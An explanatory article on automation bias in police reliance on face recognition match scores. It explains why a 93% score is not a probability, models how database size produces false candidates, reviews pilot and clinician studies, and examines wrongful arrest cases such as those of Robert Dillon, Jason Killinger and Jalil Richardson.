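# Automation bias in police use of match scores, and the case of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

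## What a match score measures and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight against other evidence, or to rely on it in place of that evidence. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits. It is now a concern in public services where staff receive a computed number about a person, such as police work with face recognition and child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to score hotline reports about families from 1 to 20.

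In December 2023 an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, was looking for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's. A sergeant at another agency ran pictures of the suspect through a face search, and the officer wrote in the case notes that the photos had revealed "a 93% match on facial features" to a man named Robert Dillon. The officer phoned Dillon the same afternoon. As Dillon remembers the call, the officer said "I'm convinced it was you", and repeated it after Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had never been to the town. This account is one side's allegations, taken from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's lawsuit over the arrest that followed, which the American Civil Liberties Union has published.

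### From probe image to candidate list

Face recognition does two jobs. In verification, the software compares two pictures and reports whether they match, as when a phone unlocks or a border gate checks a passport. In identification, it compares one picture with a collection. A police search is identification, and most of the problems with match scores come from the size of the collection.

The search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. It often comes from a surveillance camera, so the face may be small, badly lit, turned away or partly covered. The pictures in the database are mostly mugshots and driver's license photographs, taken in good light with the person facing the camera. The ACLU argues in its filing that comparing a poor picture with good ones lowers accuracy further.

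Next the software finds the face, sometimes resizes or enhances it, and turns it into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that engineers train a neural network to do this using pairs of photographs. Training adjusts the network's parameters, typically tens of millions of them, to raise the similarity of pairs that show the same person and lower the similarity of pairs that show different people. Nobody lists the features the network should use, which is one reason it is hard to say what a particular score has measured.

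The software then compares the probe's template with every template in the database and computes a match score for each pair. Vendors also call this score a similarity score or a confidence score. A search of 38.5 million pictures produces 38.5 million scores, nearly all of them low.

Most of those scores never reach a human. Many systems have a threshold, a score below which they discard the pair. According to POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, some of the live systems that British police point at crowds use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more of the people police are looking for. Searches made after a crime can work differently. The British retrospective system, which police used 252,798 times in 2024, lists the most similar images from a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records.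 A search that only ranks faces will always return somebody, whoever is in the probe image.

The search returns a candidate list, which can hold dozens or even hundreds of faces depending on the settings, and the right one may be far down the list. The probe shows one person, so at most one person on the list can be a correct match.

The last step is human review. In Britain an operator checks the candidates and passes matches on to the investigating officers. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that such a check is enough by itself, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases, where a reviewer may be unable to correct them. The detective who receives the match may also know very little about the search. The ACLU filing alleges that the Jacksonville Beach officer received a name and a percentage, but not the number of candidates, their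 scores or any warning about picture quality.

### Why 93 is not a 93% chance

A match score measures how close two templates are, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. Dillon's lawyers have an interest in saying so, but the Federation of American Scientists, which has no part in the lawsuit, also warns that the confidence level a system attaches to a match may not correspond to the true probability that the match is right.

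The score depends on two pictures and an algorithm, but the chance that a candidate is the culprit also depends on factors such as whether the culprit is in the database, how many other people are in it, and how often two strangers score that high. Any of these can change while the score stays at 93.

The vendor also chooses the scale. Some systems report a percentage, some a number between 0 and 1,000, and some a decimal between 0 and 1. Suppose an engineer squared every score in a system that uses decimals. A 0.93 would become 0.86, but every search would return the same faces in the same order, and if the threshold were squared too, the system would be as accurate as before. So a 93 from one product can't be compared with a 93 from another. Neither score means much until someone has counted how often pictures of different people score that high.

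A higher threshold on one system is not necessarily stricter or safer than a lower threshold on another, as two British figures from POST illustrate. London's Metropolitan Police ran its live cameras at a threshold of 0.6 in 2024–25, and 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct. In 2025 tests of one system that UK police use, run at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate for Black women was 9.9%. The two figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems.

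If the culprit's picture is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever the scores. The candidates will still resemble the person in the probe image, because the search picked them out of millions for that resemblance. The bigger the database, the closer the best lookalike is likely to be. A high score for an innocent person is therefore an ordinary result of a large search, even when the software works correctly.

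A risk score such as the AFST's forecasts an event that may or may not happen to a family, whereas a match score compares two existing images. Whether those images show the same person is already fixed when the search begins.

### What the size of the database does to a match

A rough calculation shows how much the database matters. The numbers are illustrative except for the size of the database, which is that of FACES, a system the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for police across the state. FACES held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU filing.

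Four quantities go in:

- N, the number of images in the database
- f, the false match rate, meaning the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold
- p, the chance that the culprit is in the database
- h, the chance that the culprit's picture passes the threshold if it is there

On average, one search then yields N × f false candidates and p × h true ones, so the share of candidates who are the culprit is p × h / (p × h + N × f).

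Even with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 38.5 million images will return about 38 images of innocent people. If the culprit has a 50% chance of being in the database and, if present, a 90% chance of passing the threshold, the expected number of true candidates per search is 0.45. A candidate picked at random from the lists of many such searches would therefore be the culprit about 1% of the time. The table keeps the 50% and 90% figures fixed and varies the rest.

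| Images in the database | False match rate | Expected false candidates | Expected true candidates | Share who are the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38.5 million | 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 0.45 | about 1% |
| 38.5 million | 1 in 10 million | 3.85 | 0.45 | about 10% |
| 38.5 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.385 | 0.45 | about 54% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 0.45 | about 99.8% |

The top and bottom rows use the same algorithm at the same threshold. A detective who had narrowed the field to 1,000 people, with an even chance that the culprit was among them, could put great trust in a match. The same score from the state-wide database would be nearly worthless without other evidence. At one in 100 million, the state-wide search becomes useful, but almost half of the candidates are still innocent. The 54% in that row also depends on the assumed chance that the culprit is in the database.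 If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, the 54% drops to about 19%.

The calculation leaves out several factors, some of which raise the odds that a candidate is the culprit and some of which lower them. Officers look at the top of the list, where the culprit is more likely to be, so the real odds for a first-ranked candidate are better than the table suggests. But a false match rate measured on clean photographs is a poor guide to errors on a grainy still. The Federation of American Scientists puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings with cooperative subjects, and describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. The database can also hold several images of the same person. Someone with a license photograph and four mugshots is in it five times, which gives the culprit more chances to match but also lets one innocent lookalike fill several places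 on the list. Errors are more common for some people than others, as the British tests showed. The calculation also excludes everything else known about the candidate. Living 300 miles from a restaurant where the suspect was a regular customer, for example, should greatly lower the odds.

Published error rates need to be used carefully in such a sum. POST reports a false positive rate of 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police's live cameras. There were ten false alerts, and ten is 0.0003% of about 3.3 million, so the rate seems to be per face scanned. The software compares each face with a whole watchlist, so the rate per comparison must be far lower. Mistakenly using 0.0003% as f would predict about 115 false candidates for every search of the Florida database.

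### What automation bias is

Automation bias is broader than an officer's mistaking a score of 93 for a probability, and it can affect people who understand the score perfectly well. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the classic definition in *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots in simulated flights. They used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A pilot takes one by reading the message that sums up the instruments instead of the instruments themselves.

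Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when police arrest an innocent person because a face search returned that person's name. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a detective drops a good suspect because the search did not return the suspect's name.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early cockpit experiment by Mosier and colleagues from 1992, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

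Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a more controlled test in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target, reported points on a map and reset gauges that strayed into the red. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

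Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. This difference is convincing evidence of the omission effect. The commission figures have no such comparison, because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow. Students with the aid obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student obeyed none of them, and 23% obeyed all six. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so removing the aid would have eliminated the bias but lowered overall accuracy.

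One explanation for automation bias is that people avoid effort, and a ready-made answer saves them some. Another is that they trust the machine too much, believing it knows better than they do. The second explanation fits Skitka's students poorly. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed its mistakes.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency and that similar attentional processes drive both. Complacency means that operators check a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention. Earlier researchers had treated the two separately. Trust also plays a part, since an operator who relies on the aid has less reason to look elsewhere. They found the bias in novices and experts, and in individuals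 and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues point to later evidence, mostly from medicine, that the bias also appears when people have only one task to attend to. Alberdi et al. (2009) object more generally that complacency is too easy a diagnosis, because an operator deciding under uncertainty may rely on the computer for reasons that vary with the case, the operator's skill and the tool's design.

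Jovchevski and colleagues also make the definition stricter, counting an error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's output was available. A detective who follows a false match when no evidence contradicts it has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias in this sense. They separate weak automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. They treat the weak kind as close to negligence and the strong kind as deference, in which the person gives the machine's output more authority than the evidence. On Dillon's account of the phone call, the officer heard the contrary evidence and was not persuaded by it, which would put the case nearer to the strong kind.

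Automation bias depends partly on a tool's design. People tend to rely more on a tool when it recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it doesn't indicate how certain its result is in each case. A match score looks like such an indication, but it isn't a probability, so it may instead increase reliance by making a weak candidate look like a near-certain match.

### How researchers measure it

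Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on health care, proposed measuring automation bias by recording a person's judgment before and after they see the machine's advice. The researcher then counts the cases in which the first judgment was correct but the advice and the second judgment were both wrong. Medical researchers call these negative consultations. Counting how often people agree with wrong advice is not enough, because they might have made the same mistake alone.

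The rates of automation bias in two studies of doctors look small. Goddard's 2012 thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, describes a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues of two diagnostic programs. After using the software, doctors added the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and dropped a correct diagnosis of their own in 6%. In an experiment for the thesis, Goddard gave 26 family doctors 20 prescribing problems each, with software advice that was right 70% of the time. The doctors improved their answer in 13.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 5.2%, so accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

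The 5.2% figure understates the risk to patients when the advice is wrong, because it is a share of all cases, including many in which the bias could not have occurred. The advice was wrong in only 30% of cases, and the doctors were right beforehand in about half of those, so they had a correct answer to abandon in roughly 15% of all cases. If wrong advice caused all the switches, doctors gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when the software contradicted it.

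*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to judgments of images, a task closer to comparing faces. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 pictures of tissue, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction. Accuracy improved overall. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinical cutoff moved to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also fell. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the errors larger. The AI may not have caused all of the switches, because such estimates are known to vary widely and the experts might have changed a few answers after two weeks anyway.

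People who agree with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* was a randomized study in which software produced a diagnosis in every consultation but showed it to only some of the doctors. When the software was wrong, the doctors' diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the second group, a reader would have attributed all of the 57% to the software. The same confusion can arise with face searches, because a false candidate looks like the culprit, and a person who compared the two pictures without a score might make the same mistake.

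Much larger effects appear when experimenters build up trust first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. These gaps overstate the harm somewhat, because they include the help from correct suggestions as well as the damage from wrong ones.

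Goddard's measure fits a detective's work poorly. A detective who receives a name from a face search has usually never thought about that person before, and so has no earlier judgment to abandon. The measure suits an examiner who compares two faces before and after seeing a score, or any worker who forms a view of a case before seeing the computer's score.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and algorithm aversion

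Several related errors look like automation bias, and some authors use the terms loosely. Anchoring is the pull of an early piece of information on a later judgment. The information can come from anywhere, and the judgment need not end up wrong. Researchers often measure anchoring as the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from a first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first guesses 20%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5, which may be sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite work which holds that a weight of about half is rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. In their own data, the AI's prediction counted almost as much as the expert's first estimate. Moving toward a machine's answer is automation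 bias only when the person gives that answer more weight than it deserves.

Confirmation bias is the selective treatment of evidence to favor something one already believes. The belief can come from a tip, a hunch or a prejudice, without any machine. In a police inquiry, confirmation bias can follow automation bias. An officer first accepts a candidate because the software returned the name, then looks for evidence that supports the choice and explains away the rest. An observer who sees only the second stage will find it hard to tell how much the score contributed to the failure.

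Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, the tendency of people who have seen a system err to discount its advice even when it performs better than they do. Goddard calls the resulting failures errors of dismissal and gives the example of clinicians who switch off or ignore the alarms on monitoring devices. In the literature Goddard reviewed, underuse of automation had received far more study than overuse. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the score, is not necessarily an improvement. If the doctors in Goddard's experiment had ignored the software, they would have avoided harmful switches in 5.2% of cases but lost its help in 13.1%.

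## The case that police let the score replace the investigation

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Innocence Project (a group that works to free wrongly convicted people) and the lawyers of people arrested after false matches argue that officers treat a candidate from a face search as an identification, when they are supposed to treat it as a tip. They say officers then skip the work that would expose a mistake, or do it without changing their minds. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which the Innocence Project joined in a New Jersey appeal, calls face searches "inherently subjective and error-prone".

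They argue that a search of a large database nearly always turns up somebody who resembles the culprit. A high number makes the resemblance look like proof, with what Dillon's lawyers call "an unwarranted aura of scientific certainty". An officer who feels certain has little reason to check an alibi and explains away whatever doesn't fit. When a witness or a colleague looks at the same face and agrees, the officer counts the agreement as new evidence, although the face came from the same search. By the time a judge reads the warrant application, the case looks well supported.

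Most of what is publicly known about these arrests comes from civil lawsuits, and some of it is more reliable than the rest. A complaint makes allegations without proving them. Witnesses in depositions testify under oath, but they often have a stake in the outcome. Defendants sometimes admit particular facts while denying that they broke the law.

Courts have found much less. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in the city of Florence had arrested for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".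 At this stage, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many damages suits. The ruling is clear on the law but does not establish what the detective did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes that the plaintiff's account is true.

### Jason Killinger and the 100% match

Jason Killinger, a long-haul UPS driver, went to the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, on a break in September 2023. Its face recognition system matched him with a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid Real ID driver's license in his own name, but a Reno police officer arrested him anyway.

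The officer explained the decision to Killinger at the time, in an exchange reproduced in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. He told Killinger that the software "says it's a 100% match", and that a reasonable person would look at the software, the pictures and the license photograph and conclude that "all three are the same person, just two different IDs with two different names". He therefore treated the license, which should have cleared Killinger, as a sign of fraud, and suggested that someone at the Nevada motor vehicle department might have helped him obtain it.

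Other officials reached a different conclusion. An attorney in the city prosecutor's office could not confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the case to a detective. The detective watched body camera footage of the man who had received the trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the motor vehicle department. Court records show that the police department ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

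The arresting officer testified in a deposition that Reno police, by custom and policy, accepted matches from reputable businesses as a means of identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. After attending a training session on face recognition, he admitted that he would not make the same decision again. This is some of the best evidence for the plaintiffs because it comes from the person who made the decision. But describing the arrest as normal practice also suits the officer, because it moves some of the blame to the city, and people often say in hindsight that they would have acted differently.

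Evidence from the casino suggests that a score of 100% meant very little there. A former Peppermill security officer said in a sworn declaration that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false and that employees joked about them. He described up to a dozen false alerts a day with a score of 100%, some for people who looked nothing like the person in the database. The casino's security director had testified that about 10% of alerts were false. By these estimates, a police officer who made an arrest on every alert would arrest the wrong person between about 10% and 50% of the time. Both estimates cover alerts of every score, so the error rate among alerts at 100% could be different, and neither seems to rest on a systematic count.

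The casino settled with Killinger. In late March Judge Miranda Du allowed his lawyers to add the city of Reno as a defendant over its training. Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project took up his cause in September 2026. They argue in a brief that the city is liable because it did not teach officers what a similarity score is. In October Killinger's lawyers asked Du to find the city liable without a jury trial. They have also hired a policing expert, who says the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man. If the expert is right, the officer made a legal mistake unrelated to the software.

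### Robert Dillon and the 93% match

The complaint by Robert Dillon's lawyers gives the most detailed account of what an officer did after a match. It describes the Jacksonville Beach investigation almost day by day, but its claims are still only allegations.

Since April 2022, the department had instructed officers in a general order that face search results are "strictly investigative leads" and that any action must rest on the agency's own determination of identity. The order did not explain how to make that determination. According to the ACLU, it had no standard for picture quality, no definition of corroboration, no requirement for supervisor review and no guidance on what to tell a judge.

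The complaint also describes a very poor probe image. An officer had used a cell phone to photograph a computer screen playing the restaurant's surveillance video. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that the sergeant searched with these photographs, although police could have obtained stills exported from the video.

After the 93% result arrived on December 15, 2023, the investigating officer called Dillon, who denied everything. Dillon says he mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose and offered to cooperate. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been working on the night of the incident. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy and had not seen or heard everything that happened between the man and the child, but she knew the man by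 sight and had described him as a regular customer. Police never showed the child any photographs.

The officer also asked for license plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles. No reader in Duval County had recorded either of them on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The case file then has no entries from January 19 until July 31, 2024, when the officer applied for a warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

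The application gave the 93% figure and reported that the manager had picked the same man as the face search. Dillon's lawyers list what it left out:

- the negative result from the plate readers
- the manager's description of the suspect as a regular, and the fact that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away
- the phone call, with Dillon's denial and his description of the scar
- the poor quality of the picture
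- the department's own rule that a search result is only a lead

Leaving out the manager's description was more serious than leaving out the plate-reader search. The negative search was only weak evidence in Dillon's favor, because plate readers miss many journeys and a suspect can arrive in someone else's car. The manager's description was much stronger evidence. If she was right that the man came in regularly, he almost certainly lived nearby, and if she was wrong, her identification of Dillon from the photographs was less reliable too. The application included her identification but left out her description, so the judge saw only the part of her account that pointed to Dillon.

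The plate search complicates the claim that the score replaced the investigation. The officer made a check that could have supported or weakened the match, and went ahead after it came back negative. Dillon's lawyers themselves write that the officers "built a case to confirm" the match, which is closer to confirmation bias than to automation bias.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to post bond and faced months of prosecution before the state dropped the charges. In the suit, filed on June 10, 2026, he asks for damages and policy changes, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. Action News Jax asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, whose sergeant ran the search, about the case for *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*, but the office declined to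 comment on pending litigation.

### Jalil Richardson and the 85% match

The same sheriff's office had its own false match less than a year after Dillon's arrest. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a supermarket parking lot, and found out it was stolen when he tried to register it. Investigators ran a face search using surveillance video, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work at the time of the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and, after extradition, another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

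The authorities accept most of the facts in this case but dispute what they mean. The State Attorney's Office told Action News Jax that the 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of evidence the law requires for an arrest. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had decided the matter. It also called the score a "probability rating", which is the misreading the plaintiffs complain of.

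The two eyewitnesses were the buyer and the buyer's brother, and both identified Richardson from photo lineups. Reason found no other investigative step in the case. A year earlier, when a reporter asked about Dillon, Sheriff T.K. Waters had said that he would throw out of his office anyone who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, and that there had better be a lot more. In Richardson's case police also had the two identifications, but whether those added anything depends on how reliable a lineup is after a face search has picked the suspect.

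### How a lineup repeats the algorithm's error

A photo lineup, or photo array, tests a witness's memory. Police place the suspect's picture among pictures of people they know to be innocent, called fillers, and ask the witness whether the culprit is there. The ACLU's lawyers argue that a face search spoils this test when its candidate is innocent:

1. The software selects the candidate because his face resembles the culprit's.
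2. An officer chooses fillers who resemble the candidate, so that he doesn't stand out.
3. The fillers therefore resemble the culprit only indirectly, and usually less than the candidate does.
4. The witness compares the photographs with a memory of the culprit and picks the closest one, which is the candidate.
5. The officer records this as an independent confirmation of the match.

The procedure works better when police have found the suspect another way, such as through a fingerprint or a phone record. An innocent suspect found that way has no particular reason to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness who guesses is about equally likely to pick any of the six pictures.

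Some invented but plausible numbers show how much this matters. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and half of them wrongly pick someone when he isn't. In an ordinary lineup of six, an innocent suspect gets a sixth of those wrong picks, or about 8% of witnesses. Witnesses are then 60/8.3, or about 7.2, times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so a pick multiplies the odds of his guilt by 7.2. If the innocent suspect is instead a lookalike from a face search, and 40% of witnesses pick him while the fillers share the other 10%, a pick multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5.

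| Chance that the candidate is the culprit before the lineup | After a pick in an ordinary lineup | After a pick in a lineup built on a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 7% | about 1.5% |
| 10% | about 44% | about 14% |
| 54% | about 89% | about 64% |

The starting values come from the earlier calculation for a state-wide database. In the middle row, a witness's pick in an ordinary lineup would raise the candidate's chance of being the culprit to about 50%. If the pick follows a face search, he is still probably innocent, even though the witness is just as confident.

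Dillon's lawyers say that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match. That goes slightly too far, since a witness may reject a lookalike after remembering something the camera did not record, such as a scar or eye color. A witness who picks nobody also gives police useful evidence in the candidate's favor. But a pick is weaker evidence when the lookalike is closer, and larger databases produce closer lookalikes. A second witness helps less than one might expect, because if Richardson was picked for his resemblance to the seller, that resemblance would have misled both brothers. In a brief for another plaintiff, Porcha Woodruff, the ACLU argued that the match and the lineup together did not establish probable cause, according to its summary in *Woodruff v. Oliver*.

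Lineups of this kind appear in about half of the known American cases. In their April 2026 ACLU article *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler counted at least seven among 14 wrongful arrests. Richardson's case made it eight of 15, which is why the figure in the amended Dillon complaint, filed in July, is "more than half".

In several other cases, an officer confirmed the match by comparing the pictures. Maryland transit police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in March 2022 after a false match and a visual identification by an officer. In England, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes after a search of the national database matched him with a suspect on security footage. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying that it was based on its officers' own visual assessment, according to the Guardian.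 That may well be true, but the officers made their assessment after the match, of a face that the software had returned because it resembled the suspect's. The same resemblance could therefore lead both the software and the officers to a wrong match, even though the officers made their own comparison.

### Arrests without a high score

An older case from Jacksonville suggests that police can defer to a match even without the impressive numbers that the plaintiffs emphasize. In 2015, detectives investigating a $50 crack cocaine deal ran a poor photograph of the suspect through FACES, Florida's statewide database. The algorithm assigned low confidence to its result, but an analyst still sent officers Willie Allen Lynch's photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit.

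Unlike the people in the other cases, Lynch was convicted, and a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction in 2018. He maintained that the match was false, but the courts did not give him enough access to the search results to argue the point. His case shows that a low score can fail to reach the investigating officers, who received only a name, a criminal record and a colleague's opinion. The criminal history may have influenced the analyst more than the search result did. The case does not prove that the software picked the wrong man, and Lynch is not on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests.

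In Yu and Wessler's account of Kimberlee Williams's arrest, information was lost in the same way, though no score was mentioned. Someone had impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told police in the first county that face recognition software had identified her, without saying who had run the search or how. The investigator wrote to the other two counties, saying only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

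One anonymous search led to warrants in three counties, and two of the police forces may not have known about it. Detectives compared the pictures and thought the two women looked alike. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and says she had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, also spent nearly six months in jail, over bank thefts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. A neighboring police department had run the face recognition search and passed on her name. In its answer to her $10 million lawsuit, Fargo admitted that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training. It denies that the detective relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

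In Lipps's case, it is not clear that the software made a mistake. Wendela reports in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the thief had used a fake ID, and that the search was connected to the photograph on that ID, not to a confirmed picture of the thief. The search returned a picture of Lipps from social media. If the thief had put Lipps's face on the card, the software found the right face and police drew the wrong conclusion from the match. Richardson's case raises the same doubt. Action News Jax reported that the seller of the stolen car had handed over a fake Georgia ID, and that investigators used both the ID and the video in their search.

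Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a clearer example. A man on a dating app tried to arrange a meeting with someone he believed to be a 13-year-old girl, and sent two photographs he had copied from a stranger's Facebook page. Police searched with the photographs, found the stranger and arrested him. The search had correctly identified the man in the pictures, so even a perfect algorithm with an accurate score would have led police to the same innocent man.

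### How many arrests are known

The ACLU keeps the most widely cited count of wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. It lists by name people publicly known to have been arrested because police relied on a wrong result. The earliest arrest listed is Nijeer Parks's, in New Jersey in February 2019, and three of the people were arrested in Detroit. The total rose from 14 in April 2026 to 15 in July, after Richardson's case became public.

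Two later reports, of Osorio's arrest in Kentucky and of the arrest of the Jacksonville man whose Facebook photographs were stolen, would bring the total to 17 by December 2026. A strict reading of the ACLU's rule would exclude the Jacksonville arrest because the match was correct. Jason Vernau's arrest in Miami would make 18. It was among the eight wrongful arrests The Washington Post knew of in January 2025, but it is not on the ACLU's list. The number of known cases is therefore between 15 and 18, depending on which list one starts from and what one counts as a wrong result.

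The true number is probably higher, because cases can take years to surface. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and the public learned of it in January 2025. The delay was almost five years for Williams. Many of the wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 may still be unknown.

Some cases may never come to light, because a defendant can't challenge a search that nobody has disclosed. The ACLU says that police hid their reliance on face recognition from the court when they sought warrants for Williams. According to the summary of a defense-side brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, a detective was warned that a search result was only a lead, then removed every mention of the technology from a search warrant application. An innocent person who pleads guilty to a minor charge, or whose charges are dropped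 after a night in jail, may never find out how police identified them.

The broadest look at ordinary practice is a Washington Post investigation from January 2025. Reporters reviewed records from 23 police departments that had kept detailed information about their face searches, and found that 15 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This was mostly against the departments' own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In another, they wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

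The Post's review supports the plaintiffs with good evidence that officers skip the corroboration their policies require, since it draws on departments' own files and not on people who had sued. But 15 out of 23 is not a national rate. The United States has thousands of police departments, few of them keep such records, and those that do may be more careful than the rest or may use face recognition more. The figure also counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that made one such arrest counts as much as a department that made fifty. And some of the people arrested without corroboration were presumably guilty, so the review does not show how often skipping that step puts an innocent person in jail.

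### Did the score cause the failure?

The case files are convincing evidence that police failed to make checks that required no knowledge of how face recognition works. Police could have asked Richardson's employer for the time cards before extraditing him. They could have checked the surveillance video for the scar on Dillon's face. Yu and Wessler add that Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

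It is much harder to show that the score was the reason officers didn't make those checks. That would require knowing what the same officer would have done with the same candidate but no score, or with a name from an anonymous caller. The case files can't show this, because each case happened only once. Police were arresting innocent people on weak identifications long before they had face recognition, and an overworked or careless officer may not check an alibi, wherever the name came from.

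Killinger's arrest comes closest to showing that a match score caused an arrest, because the officer cited the 100% match aloud while deciding what to do, though he also cited the pictures. Dillon's recollection of his phone call is weaker evidence, because the officer cited the mugshot and the surveillance footage, not the 93% score. The score may have influenced how the officer saw the pictures, but the resemblance alone may have fooled him, as it could have if the database had returned Dillon's face without a score.

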